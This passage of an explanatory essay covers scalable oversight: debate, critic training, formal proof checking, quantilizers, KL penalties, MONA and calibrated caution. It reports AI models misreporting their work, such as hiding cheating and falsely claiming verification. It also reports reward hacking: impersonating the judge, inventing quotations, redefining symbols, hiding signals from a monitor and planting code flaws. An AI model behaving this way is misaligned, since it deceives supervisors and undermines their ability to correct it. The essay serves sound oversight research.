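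The news site Forkast reports similar behaviour towards users by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often left its cheating out of its summaries or played it down, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. The card also reports that the model reasoned more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, about how it would be graded. This comparison doesn't establish a trend in how often models mislead users, because it covers only two models and such reasoning doesn't always lead to a misleading claim.

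In April 2026, Redwood Research's writer expected developers to fix much of this, and gave a 70% chance that it would fall greatly within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. But the writer thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that is extremely hard to check, where experts often disagree and judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing one.

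## Making supervisors stronger with AI help and checkable work

Supervisors can have other AIs look for faults in an AI's work, and those helpers should get better as AI in general does. Methods that aim to let weaker supervisors judge stronger AIs are called *scalable oversight*. If one of them works, the argument's fifth premise fails, because the supervisor's judgement would improve along with the AI. Developers can also ask for work in a form that a program can check, so less depends on human judgement.

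### What the supervisor has to know

In 2016 Christiano wrote that to supervise an AI adequately, the supervisor must know everything the AI knows about how good the AI's action is. He called the problem of meeting this condition *informed oversight*.

As Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains, a supervisor can fail to meet it even when smarter than the AI. The score has to be an efficient estimate of true value relative to the AI, which means that the AI cannot predict whether the score for a given action y will be too high or too low:

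E_A[U(y) − V(y)] = 0 for every y,

where E_A is what the AI expects. If this holds, the action with the highest expected score is also the best action as far as the AI can tell. The supervisor can still make mistakes, even large ones, as long as the AI cannot foresee them.

In the worst case, the AI picks an action because it has found that the supervisor overrates it. Suppose that among software patches that look alike, nine in ten are sound and worth 70, while one in ten has a hidden fault and is worth −30. A supervisor who cannot tell them apart sensibly scores each at the average, 60. If the AI can tell them apart and the faulty ones are easier to write, it will write only those and get 60 for each patch worth −30.

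A smarter supervisor may not be able to stop this, because the AI has information the supervisor lacks about how it produced its work. An AI that multiplies two large primes has the factors of the product, but a much better mathematician given only the product may be unable to find them. Similarly, if an AI copies a story from an obscure book, a more talented writer might take the story for original work.

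The supervisor could refuse every action whose merits are unclear. That would block sound patches as well as faulty ones, and more good actions would be lost as the AI found more that work for reasons people cannot follow. It would be better to extract the AI's knowledge, for example by asking a second AI that is equally knowledgeable and benefits from exposing the first one's errors.

### How debate works

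Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called *debate*, in 2018. One AI gives an answer and argues for it. Another AI of equal ability argues against it and points out errors, and the two take turns replying. A person then decides who won. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount, which makes both AIs better at winning.

Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate grew out of attempts to break complex questions into smaller ones. For example, suppose Alice claims to know the sum of a million numbers and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then state the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two sums add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of these sums is wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice must split it again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look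 up. If Alice's total is right, she can give correct sums in every round and Bob will lose. This way, the judge never has to add up the whole list.

Most arguments do not divide so neatly, and a dishonest debater might give a long one with a flaw that the honest debater cannot locate. Theorists have therefore looked for rules under which the honest debater provably wins. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), earlier proofs covered only limited classes of problems. The paper offers new rules with worst-case guarantees.

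Debate rules alone cannot protect a judge who makes predictable mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Debate reduces how much the judge has to evaluate, but the judge's exploitable errors still matter in what remains.

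### Early experiments

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Consultancy is close to the worst case of ordinary supervision, because nobody points out the AI's errors.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The simple argument implies the opposite, that harder selection for persuasiveness will mislead a judge more. But in a debate, selection strengthens both sides, and the judge benefits if the extra skill helps the debater defending the truth more than it helps the other. In this case, the debater defending the truth probably had better passages to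 quote.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on nine sets of questions, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics, debate did little or no better than having the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, though by less than in previous studies.

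When the AI chose which answer to defend, judges in consultancy, where it had no opponent, found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued against it, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones.

These experiments used existing models without training them to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the models had this training, while training models for consultancy brought no such gain.

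### Training against a critic

The best evidence that debate can limit reward hacking comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct, and its votes supplied the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

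Without a critic, the AI learned to fool the judge. It put remarks impersonating the judge in its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The AI's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the less the judge believed the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't have to guess when to stop.

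The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but made subtle errors harder to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge. The researchers think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

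Debate thus limited one kind of search for ways to fool the judge but introduced another. The critic's tricks did not stop the solver from improving, which is what matters if people use only the solutions. But the tricks would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the critic to decide whether a particular action was safe.

In a further test, the researchers trained the critic on known answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. This matters for informed oversight because an AI can know that an answer is wrong and still struggle to get a weaker judge to see it.

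### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why debate helps in some experiments and not in others. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, and added a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three pairings, the critic made the judge clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones and reduced the rate at which it approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

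In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the others, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further replies added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests a test developers could run before relying on a critic.

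The same researchers' *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that the judge must also be above a certain level of capability. If so, a stronger critic will not always compensate for a weak judge. Critics will keep improving as AI does, but an unaided person's ability to check their claims will not.

Most of these judges were AIs, but Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They selected participants so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

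| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argues for an answer | 51% | 49% |
| Two AIs debate | 41% | 58% |
| Two AIs debate, then people vote, weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate helped people choose the right answer, and having several judges helped further. But individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges were laypeople reading short arguments, so trained supervisors with more time might do better. More confident judges were more reliable. In a pooled sample, those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A supervisor could approve only what the judges are confident about, though training might then favour whatever makes them confident.

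Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters because developers who train on millions of examples will mostly have to use AI judges.

### How far help can stretch

Supporters of debate need not claim that it works at every level of capability. In the same 2021 discussion, one participant replying to Yudkowsky's account of the sentence machine accepted that a strong enough search would break the operator's judgement. The participant hoped that debate would raise the complexity of the arguments people can reliably judge, and that it would fail only after people had used it to find a better solution, but had no strong view on whether that hope was justified.

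Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in capability. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating G and the AI it oversees has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An AI rated 400 points above its opponent wins ten games out of eleven. Each model had one rating for general ability and separate ratings for how well it played each side of an oversight game. The researchers fitted lines to these ratings, then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the AI was 400 points ahead in general ability.

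| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate did barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins, which makes the figure for Debate look much better by comparison.

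The detailed results are less discouraging than the totals. In Debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Mafia, general ability helped players detect deception more than it helped them deceive. Stronger models did better at planting backdoors mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. These findings are evidence against the idea that deception always outpaces detection. But the models played roles that researchers had assigned, and none had learned to deceive an overseer through long training.

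### Chains of successors

Developers could try to avoid a large capability gap between supervisors and the AI they check by moving in small steps. People would check an AI only slightly more capable than they are. Once they trusted it, it would help them check a slightly stronger successor. Kenton and Janzer's team expect something like this to be a natural way for AI development to proceed, with each generation judging the training of the next.

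Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps make each check easier but add more checks that can fail. The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to three made-up cases where each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for either side. The second column gives the overseer's lead when both sides have equal general ability.

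| Total gap in ability | Overseer's lead at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 15% | 58% | 75% | 75% |

A chain can help a lot when the game favours the overseer, as in the last row, but every added step makes things worse when the game favours neither side. The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so dividing the 400-point gap into more steps would not improve them.

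Even a small chance that a check fails becomes a large risk if developers repeat the check often enough. If each generation has a 5% chance of slipping past its overseer, the chance that none of ten does is about 60%, and by the fourteenth generation it is below half. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, so that errors compound or partly cancel out. Successive models that learned from similar data may share blind spots, so a fault that one generation misses could pass through all the later checks. A generation that is secretly misaligned might also approve successors that share its goals. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people discover a failure while they can still go back to an earlier model.

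### Whether judging is easier than producing

All these methods rely on work being easier to judge than to produce. Someone who could never write a great novel may recognise one, and a sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of digital signatures, which are extremely hard to forge without the secret key but which anyone can check. Leike argues that academic research, including research on alignment, is also easier to judge than to produce.

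The difference in difficulty depends on what the judge has to establish. One failing input proves that a program is faulty, so a critic that finds one can settle the question in seconds, but no single input proves that a program has no faults. A supervisor who wants to know that an action is safe usually has to rule out every serious problem, and a critic that reports nothing may have missed a problem or had nothing to gain by reporting it.

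Checking an answer can also mean solving the problem again. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. A judge that spotted a flaw in the reasoning still had to work out whether the answer happened to be right, which is much harder than finding the flaw.

Judging work may not stay easier than producing it as AI advances. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but also become better critics. Whether supervision keeps up depends on which effect grows faster, and that may vary with the kind of work.

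### A checker that cannot be persuaded

Another participant in the 2021 discussion suggested limiting Yudkowsky's sentence machine to single steps of a mathematical proof, with the operator judging each step without seeing the rest. The participant did not expect this machine to break the operator's judgement, because a proof of a harder theorem can use more steps without using harder ones. Debate might work on any question if people could split the arguments into steps that can be judged separately, but the participant did not know whether they could.

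In mathematics, a computer can check the AI's work in place of the operator. Every step in a formal proof must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, and a proof checker such as Lean tests each step against those rules. An AI cannot flatter the checker or wear it out, even with a proof too long for any person to read.

Such a checker should never pass a wrong proof, so people can trust whatever it accepts, however hard the AI searches. As of late 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a program can check, and people can trust those proofs without trusting the AI's motives.

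People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrongly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the statement would have a trivial proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The checker would correctly accept that proof. The DeepMind agents used this kind of gap when they "solved" 34 open problems by redefining symbols.

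When software checks an AI's proof, people only need to check the statement and definitions. This is a much smaller task, since a theorem that takes a few lines to state may need thousands of lines to prove. People can also write the statement and definitions themselves and stop the AI from changing them. If the AI writes the statement and explains why it captures what they want, it can try to persuade them again. The checking software can contain bugs that a strong search may find, so mathematicians have reason to keep the trusted part of the program small and to check important proofs with more than one program.

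### What kinds of work can be made checkable

Work outside mathematics can have checkable parts too, but people usually have more left to judge.

| Work | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | Whether the statement means what they intended |
| Software with a formal specification | Whether the code meets the specification | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
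| Timetables and similar plans | Whether the plan meets each stated constraint | Whether anyone left out a constraint |
| Software with ordinary tests | The cases in the tests | All other cases |
| Research, advice and strategy | Calculations and quotations | Whether the conclusions are sound and worth acting on |

A formal proof about software is much stronger than tests because it covers every possible input. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the computer. A program could provably protect its data in a model where memory changes only when a program writes to it, and still be open to the Rowhammer attack, which changes memory cells without writing to them. An AI searching for weaknesses would have a reason to look for places where the model and the machine differ.

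Supervisors can check some work by its real-world results. A weather forecast or a battery design eventually succeeds or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of it, so an AI cannot change the outcome by persuading people. Developers can train on such outcomes if failures do little damage and results arrive quickly. But they cannot safely wait for the outcome when an action might be irreversible, and an AI may be able to tamper with the instruments that measure the result.

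Supervisors most need help with work that has neither a formal specification nor a quick test. Kenton and Janzer's team list open-ended research and difficult value judgements among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed. They also warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in these tasks than in mathematics. Developers can reduce the problem by requiring proofs and tests wherever the work allows them. But nobody has written a formal specification for "does not mislead the supervisor", so a person or another AI still has to judge whether the work meets that requirement.

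## Limiting the search, and whether an AI must search against its supervisor

If developers cannot make a supervisor impossible to mislead, they could instead make the AI search less hard for actions the supervisor will approve. The supervisor would keep the same weaknesses, but the AI would seldom find the actions that exploit them. These proposals deny the argument's sixth premise, that something will search for whatever scores highest with the supervisor. The alignment researcher Alex Turner also denies this premise, but his reason is that he thinks an AI can care about its task instead of its supervisor's verdict, and would then have no reason to look for ways to fool anyone.

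### Settling for less than the best

Armstrong proposed limited search to avoid siren worlds, the attractive futures that hide something terrible. Since acceptable worlds may far outnumber deceptive ones, he suggested choosing at random among the acceptable ones instead of taking the top-ranked world. A commenter suggested inspecting worlds one at a time and taking the first acceptable one, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than taking the best of a limited sample. Settling for a good-enough option is usually called *satisficing*.

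Using Armstrong's illustrative figures, the first world to pass inspection has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being deceptive, no matter how many worlds the inspector rejects first. If the search instead selects the top-ranked world from a sample, the chance that it is deceptive rises with each world added to the sample.

Satisficing can lower the quality of the chosen action. Suppose that true value and the supervisor's error are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1. Someone who takes the first action that scores at least 2 looks at about 13 actions on average and gets an expected true value of 1.3. The best-scoring of a million actions has an expected true value of 3.4. A higher standard would recover some of the difference, but a very high standard amounts to strict selection. In the earlier example of a subject that the supervisor barely understood, raising the lowest accepted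 score from 3 to 6 turned the average result from good to bad. Satisficing is therefore safe only if someone sets the standard low enough, and the scores alone don't show how low that is.

Armstrong also suggested choosing among few options. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no deceptive one, but they would probably include no good one either, and he guessed that finding good worlds would take at least a trillion. People could do better by picking the options themselves. If they choose 25 yes-or-no decisions that they consider important, such as whether to support a particular charity, the answers lead to 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible futures. That is few enough that a deceptive future is unlikely to be among them, and they are much more likely to include a good one than 34 million random worlds are. But if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that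 searches for whatever will impress the inspector, some of those futures would again come from an unlimited search.

### Quantilizers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes a more exact way to limit search, devised by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. A *quantilizer* needs a base distribution that people trust, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. It behaves like the person when q = 1, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the person might conceivably take.

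The safety guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Adding this up over all the actions that lead to some harmful outcome gives the limit for the outcome. If its probability under the base distribution is h, its probability under the quantilizer is at most

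h / q.

If a person would cause a certain disaster one time in a million and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes it at most one time in ten thousand, even if every disastrous action gets a top score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random apple is very likely to be safe even if nobody has checked it, but a search for the most extreme apple might choose only among bad ones.

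The table shows the trade-off for h = one in a million, with true value and error again independent and normal.

| Fraction used (q) | Highest possible chance of disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 0.0001% | No limit | 3.5 |

The limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. A more capable AI might be much better at recognising which actions will score highly, but it still could not make any of them more than 1/q times as likely. The quantilizer therefore seriously challenges the argument's eighth premise, that no remedy holds up as capability grows. The limit also restricts how much anyone gains from the extra capability.

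Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee. It can return a harmful answer only if it draws one, and the chance of drawing at least one is at most the sum of the chances on each draw, or nh. With n = 100 and h = one in a million, that is again one in ten thousand. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes this kind of sampling as a natural way to build a quantilizer from a language model, but suggests that it would probably not be worth the cost. Halving q doubles the number of samples needed and adds only one bit of selection, so a developer might do better to spend the money on a larger model.

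### Where the guarantee fails

The limit of h/q applies to a single choice. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 choices, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A person making the same number of choices would have a 1% chance.

Repeated choices are even more dangerous when a harmful plan consists of fairly ordinary steps. If a plan has five steps and a person would take each with a probability of 1%, the person would carry out the whole plan one time in ten billion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 1% could carry it out every time, if those steps scored highest. It would then be pursuing the score almost without limit, even though each step looks like something a person might do.

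Choosing among whole plans restores the limit, because h is then the chance that a person would carry out the entire plan. However, the AI must sample and compare long plans, which is harder. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated choices in a standard mathematical model with finitely many situations and actions. It gives an algorithm that finds the best policy of this kind in a reasonable time, but it assumes that costs are independent.

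The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. Nobody knows how to write down a trustworthy one, so developers would probably train a language model on human writing and ask it what a good and capable person would do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the model might describe someone who only believes they are good. Under stronger selection, it might play a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. If the model gave disastrous actions a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the limit on the probability of disaster at q = 1% would rise to 10%. A very accurate model of one person may instead assign nearly all its probability to what that person would do, which would leave the quantilizer little to choose from.

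Even a perfect model of human behaviour would protect people only against actions that humans rarely take, and flattery and overselling are common. If 2% of the actions in the base distribution oversell the work, a quantilizer with q = 1% could choose such an action every time. Quantilizers therefore protect better against what Yudkowsky fears, that a strong search will find some strange input that breaks human judgement, than against the everyday manipulation seen in RLHF experiments.

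Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the limit on expected cost also depends on the direction in which the score can be wrong. Taylor had proved that if an action's hidden cost is never negative, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This limit can fail if some hidden costs are negative. Suppose half of a person's actions are worth 100 more than their scores and half are worth 100 less. The average hidden cost is zero, so the formula would limit the quantilizer's expected hidden cost to zero. But if the overrated half gets the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 50% picks only from that half, and every action it takes has a hidden cost of 100.

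Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned. An AI trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers learned from the top-scoring fraction of a set of human demonstrations, and they outperformed the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q at 1%, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The experiments are therefore good evidence that limited selection is safer than unlimited selection, but weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

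### Penalties for leaving the original model

RLHF's KL penalty already limits search, but more loosely. In an earlier example, an AI made a one-in-a-million flawed answer a thousand times as common while barely increasing the KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 1% could make that answer at most a hundred times as common. This difference matters most when the score has heavy-tailed errors.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) also object, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that the penalty measures how far the AI has moved from the original model, which only imitates people. That may be much less than the AI's distance from the people themselves, because the imitator's data cannot rule out actions that people would never take, so it has to give them some probability. If it gives a 1 in 22,000 chance to a course of action that no person would ever take, an AI that always takes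 it has a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the imitator, roughly the same as best-of-60,000, but an infinite divergence from the people.

They prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours simple ones. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator has no record of how people respond. It cannot rule out that they would switch to some simple new behaviour, such as getting as much reward as possible. An AI can therefore wait for a simple unprecedented event and then switch to a policy with a nearly perfect score. Switching adds a KL divergence of no more than about the length of a short program that describes the event and the goal. This divergence grows extremely slowly with more human data, because simple things keep happening for the first time. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented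 road conditions despite having enormous sets of driving data.

In their experiment, one copy of the language model Mixtral played a student and a second copy played a teacher. The teacher was trained by reinforcement learning to get positive-sounding replies from the student, with a fixed budget for its KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral, and the short turns left room for more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the transcript contained a run of silences, the original model assigned a higher probability to further silence.

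With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. When another AI compared conversations, it preferred the original model's to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The experiment shows how an AI can switch to simple, high-scoring behaviour unlike a person's while staying within a small KL limit, although Mixtral is not the theorem's ideal imitator and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe.

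Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the cautious imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the AI asks a person for help. These requests become rare over time. As long as the true model of human behaviour is in the set, an AI that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people it imitates. But nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

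### Approval without rewards for later results

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that weaker optimisation may not be worth its drawbacks, because it would restrict an AI's planning in every situation, including harmless ones. The paper prefers to limit how far ahead the AI is trained to optimise.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method of this kind, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, so an early action that makes later rewards easier to get becomes more common, whether or not anyone understands why it helped. MONA credits the action at step i only with

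immediate reward at step i + approval at step i.

The approval is the supervisor's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the supervisor beforehand.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. Under MONA, it earned less total reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same reward criteria, and the difference was that MONA never credited the test-writing step with the reward for the program.

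In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for applicants of some nationalities, then used the tone of the summary to decide. With MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

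The model hid information about nationality in the tone of its summaries, but it may not have learned to do this to evade the monitor, which penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that it already tended to avoid the subject before training.

MONA removes the reward for setting up a later deception, but not the reward for deceiving the supervisor in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the AI still has an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well. The programming model could also have written a program that stored the expected answers. MONA therefore answers the sixth premise only for plans whose harm depends on several steps together. Persuasion, flattery and other one-step manipulation still require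 better supervision.

The supervisor must also give approval without seeing what the action leads to. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals in the tone came back. But this requirement can keep a system from learning some excellent actions, because they look bad in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a mistake, and a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems and suggest better monitoring first.

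### Adjusting caution from experience

Every limit on search needs a setting, such as q or the strength of a penalty, and nobody knows the right one beforehand. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the setting as the AI works. Several weaker overseers score each action the AI proposes, along with a cautious default action. Their *concern* about an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's. The AI takes the action with the highest value of

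its own rating − λ × concern,

where λ is the level of caution. After each action, λ changes by

η × (loss − target).

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. The target is the share of harmful actions that people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore cancels out 19 safe ones, which is how the method holds the share of harmful actions at 5%. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run share cannot exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the default action is always safe and the AI always chooses it when made cautious enough.

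The method was tested on 300 real software problems. For each problem, a coding agent wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model reviewed each fix ten times, seeing only four random files from the project each time.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Chosen fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
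|---|---|---|
| Always the least ambitious fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but at the 5% target the agent solved only about half as many problems as it did without oversight. In a text adventure game, however, the method cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

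The guarantee requires someone to find out after each action whether it was harmful. In the software experiment the researchers knew, because they had arranged for the flaws themselves. A supervisor whom the AI has misled reports harmful actions as safe, which lowers λ and makes the AI less cautious. If supervisors recognise only half of the harmful actions, a 5% target allows a true rate of 10%. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reports do little damage in the long run, but manipulation causes errors that all favour the AI. They also say that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. It works best where people eventually learn which actions were harmful and can tolerate some failures.

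### An AI that cares about the task

All of these methods assume an AI that would exploit its evaluator if it could. In a 2022 essay, Turner and Garrett Baker argued that this assumption describes a bad design, not AI in general. The essay compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child cares about working hard and behaving well, while the other cares only about doing what his mother would judge to be hard-working and well-behaved.

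At first both children do their homework. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and that she rates any plan more highly if it involves spending time near the teacher. Later, he finds that a meaningless sequence of scribbles would make his model of his mother return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child could become just as clever without looking for such scribbles, because scribbling to fool his mother is neither hard work nor good behaviour.

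Turner thinks building an AI to maximise an evaluator's verdict is hopeless, however simple the task. If its goal is to get a high rating for making diamonds, it will look for plans that only appear to make diamonds, so the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values. An AI that wants diamonds has good reason to avoid such plans, because being fooled by one would leave it with fewer diamonds. It could foresee that searching every possible plan would turn up many that fool its own judgement, and so choose a safer way to think. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans at a time.

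The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If one plan in a million is both harmful and convincing, someone who considers three plans has a 3-in-a-million chance of finding one. But an AI that makes a million decisions and considers three plans for each has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Replies to the objection

One commenter took Turner to be saying that people should not build systems that search for high-scoring plans. The commenter wrote that this might work if planning were not useful or if everyone could be persuaded to avoid it, but that otherwise researchers would have to learn how to get the benefits of planning without the danger. Turner replied that he had no objection to planning, only to making the evaluation itself the goal. Wei Dai worried that an AI that did not search for the best plan would lose out to one that did. Turner thought the searching AI would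 lose out, because an AI that searches through every plan must spend effort defending itself against the traps it finds.

Others questioned whether the two designs differ. A person may think up a few plausible plans and then check which would work, rather than search for the plan with the highest possible rating. One participant pointed out that this kind of guided sampling is mathematically equivalent to maximising a score with a KL penalty, so the usual worries about maximisers might still apply. Another argued that sampling a 600-token essay in praise of a company from GPT-3 should give something sensible, but searching for the single most probable essay might well give the word "good" 600 times. The equivalence holds for the whole distribution of plans and doesn't imply that each sampled plan results from an extreme search. But the penalty can fail in the ways that Cohen and colleagues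 describe, so guided sampling isn't automatically safe.

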